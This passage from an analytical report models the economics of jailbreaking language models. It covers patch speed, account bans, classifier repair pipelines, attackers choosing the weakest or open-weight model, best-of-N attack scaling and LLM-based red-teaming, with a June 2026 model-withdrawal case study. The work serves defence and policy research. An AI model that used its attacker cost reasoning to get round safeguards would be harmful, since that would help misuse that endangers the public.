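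| Length of the attacker's project | Strong safeguards, slow patches (S = $10,000, T = 100 days) | Weak safeguards, fast patches (S = $2,000, T = 4 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 20 days | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 days | $10,000 | $50,000 |

Fast patching matters more than initial strength when an attacker's project takes longer than 20 days. An attacker who needs only one afternoon of access pays S regardless of T, so only initial strength helps against them. Patching also doesn't protect copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

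T includes the time the developer takes to notice the attack. If noticing takes 60 days and fixing takes ten, reducing the fixing time to one day raises the attacker's daily cost by only 15%. If noticing takes two days, the same improvement cuts T from 12 days to three and quadruples the daily cost.

The formula also assumes that every new search costs as much as the last. If a patch blocks only the exact wording, and the attacker can find a working variant for $200, the cost of attacking the fast patcher falls from $500 a day to $50, half of what the slow patcher's attackers pay.

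### Finding flaws first or fixing them faster

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat the problem as a race. The defender finds and fixes a flaw at an average rate m, while the attacker looks for the same flaw. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker profits from it until the defender repairs it, which happens at a rate μ. The attacker does best to give up when

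m × μ ≥ v × r / c,

where v is the attacker's benefit per day of access, r is the rate of discovery per unit of effort, and c is the cost of a unit of effort.

Doubling either of its rates brings the defender equally close to deterring the attack, but as long as attacking is still worthwhile, faster repair helps more. In one illustrative setting, the right-hand side is 4 and both rates start at 1 per day. The attacker then wins half the races and keeps access for a day on average. Doubling either rate cuts the attacker's wins to 29%, but doubling the repair rate also halves the time the attacker keeps access.

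Cheap attacks strengthen the case for repair. In another setting, Majumdar and Chavan made the attacker's effort very cheap and repair capacity twice as expensive as discovery capacity. The best defence still put all its extra money into repair, and its total cost was 38% lower than that of a defender who could pay only for discovery.

These numbers are not calibrated to real attacks. The model also assumes that harm builds up steadily while the attacker has access, so it doesn't fit an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer to do all the damage.

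### From report to repair

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the time for each step of a largely automated repair. Two co-authors work for Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a classifier for screening requests and answers.

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| People confirm the threat and prepare the evidence, with at least 30 examples | 2 hours |
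| Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples | 5 hours |
| Software checks the examples and selects the most useful | 3 hours |
| The classifier retrains on eight Nvidia H100 chips | 6 hours |
| Further corrective training, if needed | 8 hours |

A repair therefore takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour and $150 per hour of staff time, the repair costs about $440 to $640, plus the cost of generating the examples. That is not much more than the $330 UK AISI spent running its automated attack. But Sangfor's classifier is small and handles only single exchanges, so a leading developer would probably pay much more to retrain and test its own.

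Patching time is counted only from when somebody notices the threat. Sangfor learns of new attacks from customers, its own red-teaming, research papers and security forums. Software also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that differ from anything in the training data, and a person then decides whether they are harmful. Automated detection can fail completely. When Ming and colleagues tested an earlier self-updating classifier, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), it never adapted to two new kinds of harmful request because they looked like ordinary traffic.

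Next, the defender has to reproduce the attack and generate variants, so that the patch covers more than one prompt. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write 1,000 variants of each kind, and retrained an input classifier on them. The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on altered versions, such as requests in Morse code instead of a simpler cipher.

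Retraining without the variants left an average attack success rate of 12% across both sets of attacks, compared with about 1.3% when retraining with all 1,000. However, Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, so an attacker who kept adapting to the patched classifier would probably do better.

Some attacks also need more than one round of retraining. *AdaptiveGuard* needed two updates to learn to stop some attacks built on stock templates, and more for requests written in Zulu or encoded in Base64. Sangfor's system closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training examples.

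The developer then has to check for false positives. Sangfor's original classifier missed 57% of harmful requests in a test on gambling and wrongly blocked 67% of harmless requests in a test on role-play. After retraining, it missed about 1% and wrongly blocked about 2%. Peng and colleagues reset their classifier's threshold after retraining to keep refusals close to the original rate, and refusals of ordinary requests barely rose.

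Finally, before deploying the new version, the developer must check that it still stops old attacks. Sangfor's software releases a version only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier threat. The score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

Sangfor retrains from scratch on all the examples it has kept to preserve old protections, so each patch slightly increases the training time for later ones. If fifteen new threats arose every two months and Sangfor kept roughly 2,400 examples for each, it would add about 216,000 examples a year. The original classifier was trained on about 200,000, so the training time per patch could double within a year.

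### Whether the patch holds

A patched system can pass the original test and still be easy to break. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes contests in which one AI agent repaired software and another attacked it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one round, the patch blocked the original attack in a test, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. A jailbreaker can't normally read a hosted classifier, so patches against jailbreaks should be harder to get around than these software patches.

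The number of related attacks that a patch covers can matter more than how quickly it arrives. Suppose there are 1,000 jailbreaks in ten families of 100, and testers come across them at random. Under a formula from Majumdar and Chavan, testers would need about 7,500 attempts on average to find them all if each patch stopped one jailbreak, but about 29 if each stopped a whole family.

The result holds only if every patch works and survives later updates. If longer conversations or new tools keep allowing new attacks, a developer could eventually fix each jailbreak and still have some unfixed on any given day.

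Most published repair times for other systems are for ordinary software flaws, which usually have a definite fix. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The security company Aurascape reported another flaw in the agent in August 2025, and OpenAI patched it within two weeks.

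Jailbreak repairs took longer. From May to August 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tested them again. The two met about once a week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI made engineering changes in response to some and retrained its classifiers in response to others.

### Bans as a running cost

An attacker who loses an account has to get another. By the end of that testing, developing a universal attack on OpenAI's full system triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off bans for the testers, but it expects that an ordinary user would eventually be banned. It doesn't say how many accounts a complete search would use up.

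Suppose one search uses up 100 accounts at $20 each, which adds $2,000 to S. If the developer patches each jailbreak after 100 days, the bans cost the attacker $20 a day. If it patches after four days, the bans cost $500 a day, because the attacker loses another 100 accounts in every new search. Bans therefore deter attackers much more when the developer also patches quickly. The attacker also loses accounts while using the jailbreak, but if each account lasts two days, replacing it would add only $10 a day.

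Investigating a banned account may also reveal the jailbreak, which shortens T. Sharing a jailbreak widely is therefore risky, but it can still be worthwhile. If a $10,000 jailbreak lasts two days because 1,000 people use it, it costs $5,000 a day, or $5 a day per user.

Patches and bans take time to work. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful answer can cause great damage. It works better when misuse takes many exchanges, or when people try a new jailbreak on minor requests before using it for dangerous ones.

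### Fable 5's 19 days offline

In June 2026, a jailbreak had consequences for Anthropic far greater than the work of patching it. On 9 June, the company had released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), company teams, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

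Amazon researchers then found the narrower jailbreak described earlier, which got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Cai and Haslett's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026), published by Politico, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the safeguards with the White House on Thursday. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to a person familiar with its discussions. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) reports that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

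At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called it unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

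The two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak justified this. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they had spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic had assured them the model was safe, but after the release they came to doubt that the guardrails were as secure as the company had suggested. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the company's handling of vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

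Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company understood the technique to be asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

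Anthropic has a strong argument about this jailbreak. Its later tests found that weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Developers can't yet prevent all narrow jailbreaks, so if any one of them justified withdrawing a model, few advanced models would stay on the market. Still, a bypass found within two days of release could have been a sign of wider weakness, and officials had to judge that risk before Anthropic published its full comparison with other models.

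Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the evidence and trained a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June, the government let Mythos 5 return to some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

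### A cost out of proportion to the attack

If the Amazon researchers spent 20 hours on the technique at $150 an hour, it cost $3,000 to find. If the withdrawal cost Anthropic $1 million a day in lost sales, the full 19 days cost $19 million, more than 6,000 times as much. The hours, hourly rate and daily loss are guesses, but a more careful estimate would probably still give a very large ratio. This ratio leaves out losses to customers who had built products on Fable 5.

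Anthropic also took on continuing obligations. To get the controls lifted, it agreed to look for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious activity, and contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised government testers earlier access to some models, help from its technical staff, and significant computing resources.

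Other developers may have to spend money too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, but it would have had to check the nationality of every user.

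The cost account therefore needs to include the developer's own losses when a jailbreak becomes known. If each publicly reported jailbreak had a 1% chance (again assumed) of causing a withdrawal that cost $19 million, its expected cost would be $190,000, far more than a typical bounty, even if nobody ever misused it. The risk of withdrawal also gives a developer reason to spend heavily on stopping jailbreaks that alarm officials, whether or not those jailbreaks are dangerous. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose to let users look for software vulnerabilities, which was much of what the Amazon technique had unlocked.

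### Matching the response to the harm

Anthropic responded by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on the severity scale introduced earlier, so that companies and governments could agree on which cyber jailbreaks need urgent action. It adds up a jailbreak's scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical).

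Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding scores works roughly like multiplying the quantities they represent. That fits the cost account, in which harm depends on the value of each use times the number of uses.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find it before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The Amazon technique would also score at or near the bottom if Anthropic's account of it is accurate.

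The scale could help a developer decide how much to pay for a faster patch. Suppose that a level 1 jailbreak causes $1,000 of expected harm a day until the developer patches it, and that each higher level causes five times as much as the level below. Suppose also that an emergency effort costs an extra $100,000 and delivers the patch ten days sooner.

| Level | Expected harm per day | Harm avoided by patching ten days sooner |
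|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| 4 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |

The emergency effort is worthwhile only at levels 3 and 4. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. Reviewers can raise the level above the calculated score, for example when no quick fix exists and T will be long, but they can't lower it.

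The level has to change with circumstances. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets no points for discoverability, but it would get full points if it leaked. The capability score falls as other models catch up.

Developers also have an incentive to give low scores to jailbreaks of their own models, so a government would probably want to check the most important scores itself. In June, a shared scale might have helped the two sides agree on how serious the Amazon technique was. It would have done less to resolve the officials' complaint that Anthropic had been reckless, because the scale rates jailbreaks, not how a company responds to them.

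## Attackers can choose the weakest model

The severity of a jailbreak and the value of any one developer's safeguards both depend partly on what attackers can get from other models. An attacker who needs a capability will look for the easiest model to get it from, so making one model harder to break may only send the attacker to another.

For each model i, let S_i be the search cost and u_i the cost per use. For an attacker who plans N uses, the price per use is

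lowest value of (S_i / N + u_i) among the models that are capable enough.

The table applies this to four imaginary models and an attacker who plans 100 uses. All the figures are assumed.

| Model | Capability score | Search cost | Cost per use | Total per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hosted | 90 | $20,000 | $5 | $205 |
| B, hosted | 85 | $10,000 | $5 | $105 |
| C, hosted | 80 | $300 | $5 | $8 |
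| D, open-weight | 60 | $50 | $1 | $1.50 |

A task that needs a score of 50 costs $1.50 per use, one that needs 75 costs $8, and one that needs 88 costs $205. If A's developer doubles its model's search cost, the price rises only for tasks that need a score above 85. C's developer can do more good with less money by raising C's search cost to $10,000, which would increase the price of a task that needs 75 from $8 to $105. Further spending would not raise that price, because the attacker would switch to B.

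### Why open-weight models are cheap to misuse

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed far less time to find a strong universal jailbreak for an open-weight model than for a well-defended closed one, and about as long as for a poorly defended closed one. According to the published summary of Davies' talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break. If that factor applies to the five hours his team needed for a well-defended closed model, an open-weight model would take 20 minutes, or $50 of expert time at the $150 an hour assumed earlier.

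The attacker saves much more after the search. Without bans or patches, T has no limit in the earlier formula for the cost of lasting access (S / T dollars a day), so the daily cost shrinks towards zero. One person can also remove the safeguards and share the modified copy, so others pay nothing for the search.

An open-weight model's resistance to jailbreak prompts gives little protection against a determined attacker. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak, but refused none of ten tasks that involved writing software exploits. CAISI left the model's trained-in refusals in place, so it treats these results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that the model refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology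 tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had similar weaknesses. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result agrees with CAISI's.

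Open-weight models can also cost less to run. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker who rents chips to run a modified copy might pay more.

### How far open-weight models lag

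The public's main protection from this is that the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. Researchers measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored about as well as a given open one and comparing the two release dates. UK AISI and CAISI used their own tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of it. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) relies on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

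| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | overall, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 93 days |
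| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, best US open-weight model, overall | 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that some estimates are too short. The UK AI Security Institute suspects that developers who trail the leaders tune their models more heavily for well-known tests. Raschka's figure of 93 days, however, is longer than the public had to wait. That period ends on 3 December, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score.

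A single estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also hides large differences between tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model in the same series, finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models finished it six and seven times. In a test of exploit-writing, the strongest closed models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

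An attacker can sometimes make up for a weaker model by trying again. If an attempt costs r and succeeds with probability q, each success costs r / q on average. Suppose an attempt costs $50 with Kimi K3 and succeeds 10% of the time, while an attempt with a closed model costs $85 and succeeds 65% of the time. A success then costs $500 with Kimi K3 and about $130 with the closed model. The attacker would still choose Kimi K3 if jailbreaking the closed model and replacing banned accounts added more than $370 per success. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and nine failed attempts on a real network might well alert its defenders.

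### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Reproducing a fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time, even though training the best model gets more expensive each year. A capability that first requires a huge computing cluster may run on a gaming computer within a couple of years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts this delay at a year or less for general performance. Strong safeguards on the leading models can therefore give everyone else time to prepare, but they can't keep a capability from attackers permanently.

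Preparation can mean fixing software, training the operators of power and water systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that such measures are a crucial complement to restricting what models can do. Toner would measure the buffer from the point when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer without delaying the release of open-weight models.

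To see what a lag is worth, suppose that an unguarded capability would cause harm of h per month if nobody had prepared. Preparation starts when the closed model appears and reduces that harm steadily to zero over P months. An open-weight model with the same capability arrives after L months. If L is no longer than P, the remaining harm is

h × (P − L)² / 2P,

and the lag has avoided h × (L − L² / 2P). The table assumes that h is $10 million and P is 12 months.

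| Lag | Remaining harm | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| none | $60 million | none |
| 2 months | $41.7 million | $18.3 million |
| 4 months | $26.7 million | $33.3 million |
| 7 months | $10.4 million | $49.6 million |

The first months of the buffer prevent the most harm. The calculation assumes that the closed model's safeguards hold for the whole period. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak after one month and the developer can't fix it, a four-month buffer shrinks to one month and the remaining harm rises from $26.7 million to $50.4 million. The harm rises by the same amount if defenders take three months to get started.

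A lag of the same length also avoids less harm when preparation is slow. If P were five years, as it might be for new vaccines, a four-month lag would avoid about 13% of the harm, compared with 56% when P is one year. UK AISI cautions that the cyber estimates may not apply to biology.

A buffer has had one fairly clear test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected defenders. They had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software by the time GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly capable, was released in August. Barry's estimate, if counted from GLM-5.3's release, implies that the newer model hadn't quite caught up with Mythos Preview, so the real buffer may have been somewhat longer.

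Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until they receive the repair. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 worked backwards from repairs that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped. The model produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A defender who uses the buffer to publish thousands of repairs may therefore help attackers for a while, unless updates go out quickly.

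### Who pays and who benefits

In the example above, a jailbreak that ended the buffer early added $23.7 million of harm, most of which would fall on people other than the developer. A developer that compares only its own costs and benefits will tend to spend too little on preventing that harm.

Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and safeguards would cost each $5 million a year. If only one company installs them, most attackers switch to the other and total harm falls by $4 million. If both do, it falls by $40 million. Each company gets back 10% of the harm its own decision prevents, through fewer lawsuits and a better reputation. The first to install safeguards therefore gains $400,000, and the second, which prevents another $36 million of harm, gains $3.6 million. Both gains are less than the $5 million cost, so neither company installs safeguards, even though society would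 be $30 million better off if both did.

If the companies' share were 20%, the second would gain $7.2 million and find the safeguards worthwhile, while the first would still gain only $800,000. Each would then be willing to pay if it could count on the other to do the same. Making companies liable for more of the harm could raise their share to that level, and a common standard could assure each company that the other will pay too.

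Real companies have two more reasons to spend on defense. A developer benefits when an attacker switches to a rival's model, even though the public doesn't, and it wants to avoid a forced withdrawal like Fable 5's. These incentives probably explain part of what the leading developers spend, but they give a developer little reason to care whether the attacker succeeds elsewhere.

### The case for a minimum standard

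Timm and colleagues propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under it, developers should use the best safeguards already common in the industry, so that no known or easily found version of a listed set of jailbreaks reliably produces practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can choose their own defences, but Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters on requests and answers, along with monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals. They argue that any frontier developer could comply, because several companies already use such defences and have described them publicly.

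Among the four models that FAR.AI tested, the cheapest chemical-weapons jailbreak cost $102 to find. If the two weaker models became as resistant as the other two, the same search would cost more than $14,200 against any of them. Extra spending by the developers of the two stronger models wouldn't have changed the $102, because attackers could still choose a weaker model.

However, a developer could train its model to block the listed jailbreaks and learn little about resisting others. Timm and colleagues say that passing doesn't guarantee security, and they plan to revise the list as attacks change. Small companies would also pay much more per exchange than large ones, as in the worked example of a company with ten million exchanges a year. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities would exempt most small companies.

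Open-weight models are harder to hold to a standard because one could pass the test on the day of its release and fail as soon as somebody altered a copy. If the standard counted altered copies, it would in effect ban open-weight models above some level of capability. Users would lose models that they can run privately, adapt and rely on without fear that the provider will withdraw them, and researchers would lose access to parameters they need for some safety work. But ignoring altered copies would leave open-weight models as the easiest for attackers to misuse once they caught up in capability.

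National rules may not apply to the relevant developers either, because the strongest open-weight models come from China. But Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so some voluntary restraint is possible.

Toner objects to trying to keep a capability away from attackers indefinitely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had proposed doing so by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and adding technical safeguards. She argues that as the computing needed for a given capability falls, such controls would have to cover ever more people and would become more invasive and less effective. But she supports delaying open releases. A minimum standard for the most capable models fits her approach reasonably well if its purpose is to protect the buffer, but its supporters shouldn't expect it to do more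 than that.

### Filtering the training data

Removing dangerous material before training might protect even altered copies of a model, because a model without refusals still can't provide information it never learned. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can prevent a model from learning dangerous capabilities while preserving harmless ones. It cites *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, on filtering as a safeguard that resists tampering. But the institute says it is unclear how precise or effective filtering can be in practice.

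Filtering the training data should add little to the computing cost. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, while running a classifier takes about two. Assuming a classifier with one billion parameters screened all the data for a model with 100 billion, it would add about a third of 1% to the training compute. That is about $330,000 on a $100 million training run, and the filtering would add no computing when people use the model. The developer would also have to pay experts to define what to remove and to test the result.

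Mistakes would be much harder to fix. If the filter removed too much, the model would be worse at legitimate biology for every user. The developer couldn't restore the knowledge for vetted scientists by switching off a classifier and would have to train a second version. If the filter missed something important, the developer might have to repeat the whole training run, and copies already released would keep the dangerous knowledge.

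Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a model can learn to find software flaws from ordinary programming. Even in biology, an attacker could pay to put the missing knowledge back. A cost of $50,000, instead of the $50 assumed for model D, would deter someone working alone, but fifty groups could share one altered copy for $1,000 each. They would pay even less if another developer released an equally capable model without the filter.

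## How costs change as models become more capable

The attack and defence prices above come from particular models at particular dates, and both sides will soon have stronger models and cheaper computing. Cheaper computing lets attackers try more often, though the gains slow once only the hardest requests are left. Stronger models help whichever side gets them first. The clearest change in the attacker's favour is that a successful jailbreak is worth more, because newer models lose much less of their ability when jailbroken.

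### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a request has an independent probability p of success. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1%, an attacker succeeds 63% of the time within 100 attempts and 99% of the time within 500.

Measured curves usually rise much more slowly than this. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why, using data from repeated attacks on several leading models with 159 harmful requests. The formula worked well for each individual request, but the odds of success varied widely between requests. The easy ones succeeded within a few attempts, and after that, further gains in the average depended on requests with a tiny chance of success.

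The table illustrates this with assumed odds. In the middle column, a quarter of the requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%. In the last column, every request has the average of those chances, about 2.8%.

| Attempts per request | Requests broken, unequal odds | Requests broken, equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 24.5% |
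| 100 | 43.5% | 94.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.2% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 90.8% | nearly 100% |

With unequal odds, the attacker has to make ten times as many attempts to break roughly another quarter of the requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of odds with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. For large N, the share of requests that remain unbroken is then about

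C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant and α is small if many requests have odds close to zero. With α at 0.4, a value they used in a simulation, ten times as many attempts would remove 60% of the remaining failures. If the price of computing halved and the attacker made twice as many attempts for the same money, the failures would fall by only 24%.

Attacks also differ in how much they gain from repetition. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A developer that tests each request only once may therefore misjudge which attack is the greater threat.

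Researchers disagree about the exact shape of the curve. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that α drifts upwards as attempts accumulate, based on tests of five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. If so, a developer that extrapolates from a small test, assuming α is fixed, will underestimate an attacker who can make many attempts. Some models also have no hard requests to slow the attacker down. Schaeffer and colleagues' data included a small Llama 3 model that was jailbroken on every request within the allowed number of attempts, and attack failures fell faster than any power law.

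Detection limits the benefit of cheap attempts. If each attempt also has a probability q of exposing the account, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is

p / (p + q − pq).

This is about 17% when p is 1% and q is the 5% assumed earlier, and about 2% when p is 0.1%. Neither figure changes when computing gets cheaper, so falling prices help attackers most against open-weight models and providers that rarely ban anyone.

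### Stronger targets

The UK AI Security Institute found little sign that more capable models are more robust to attack. It compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with the average success rate of attacks that people had devised in a public contest on the security of AI agents. The attacks covered a range of malicious requests. The correlation was very weak (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks the effort that developers put into their defences explains much more.

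This comparison could still hide a modest benefit from capability, because the models presumably also differed in their safeguards. A better test would vary model size while keeping training as similar as possible. Ehghaghi and colleagues came closer to this in June 2026 with the three Qwen2.5 chat models described earlier, and found that size helped mainly against gradient search. The table shows how many trillions of operations each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests.

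| Model size | Stock disguises | Rewriting | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |

Model size alone could account for most of the 20-fold rise for gradient search, even if the attacker needed hardly any more steps. The largest model is 14 times the size of the smallest, and running it once takes about 14 times as much computing. The totals for the other two attacks rose by less than model size did, partly because they include helper models whose size stayed the same.

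Greater capability seems to give a developer little protection by itself, but it does make some defences more effective. Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training shifted the balance further towards the defender as models grew.

### Stronger attackers

Attackers can also use language models, and capability matters a great deal when they do. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models to use them as attackers. Each attacker used up to four methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 attempts per request, on 50 requests from HarmBench. The 29 targets included leading closed models of the time.

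The attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Against a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve as the gap between the two models' scores changed. It was high when the attacker was more capable and fell quickly once the target was.

To measure the gap, Panfilov and colleagues converted each score s to log-odds, the natural logarithm of s / (1 − s), and subtracted the target's from the attacker's. Their typical curve is

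log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

For two equally capable models, this gives a success rate of about 31%. If a new model scores 80% and the best available attacker scores 70%, the predicted success rate is 15%. If a later open-weight model scores 85% and the developer hasn't improved the target's defences, the rate rises to 45%. A deployed model can therefore become easier to break without changing, which is why Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out.

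If open-weight models stay a few months behind the best closed ones, the gap between the newest models and the models criminals can use to attack them may stay roughly constant. The developer of the newest model has an advantage during those months because it can use that model for red-teaming before anyone outside has an equally capable one.

The same curve predicts that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. That forecast assumes that a person performs like a model with a fixed score of 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, but experts learn from failures, build tools and get help from other models. UK AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 also suggest that any decline has been slow. MMLU-Pro scores may not measure the right skills either, since attackers' success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of the exam than with science and engineering.

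These results seem to conflict with the institute's weak correlation. Capability explained 83% of the variation in targets' vulnerability after Panfilov and colleagues left out four early Llama models. But their targets ranged from very weak models to leading ones, and most of the attackers were weaker than the best targets. The institute used attacks devised by people, whose abilities a GPQA score may not reflect well. The four Llama models also support the institute's view, because they were much more robust than their scores predicted. This was probably due to heavy safety training, and at least some of them refused harmless requests as a result.

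Both studies counted attacks on individual requests, so neither shows how the cost of finding a universal jailbreak changes as models become more capable. Stronger attacking models should lower that cost when they can reuse what they learn from one request on the next. The four methods in Panfilov and colleagues' study didn't do this.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

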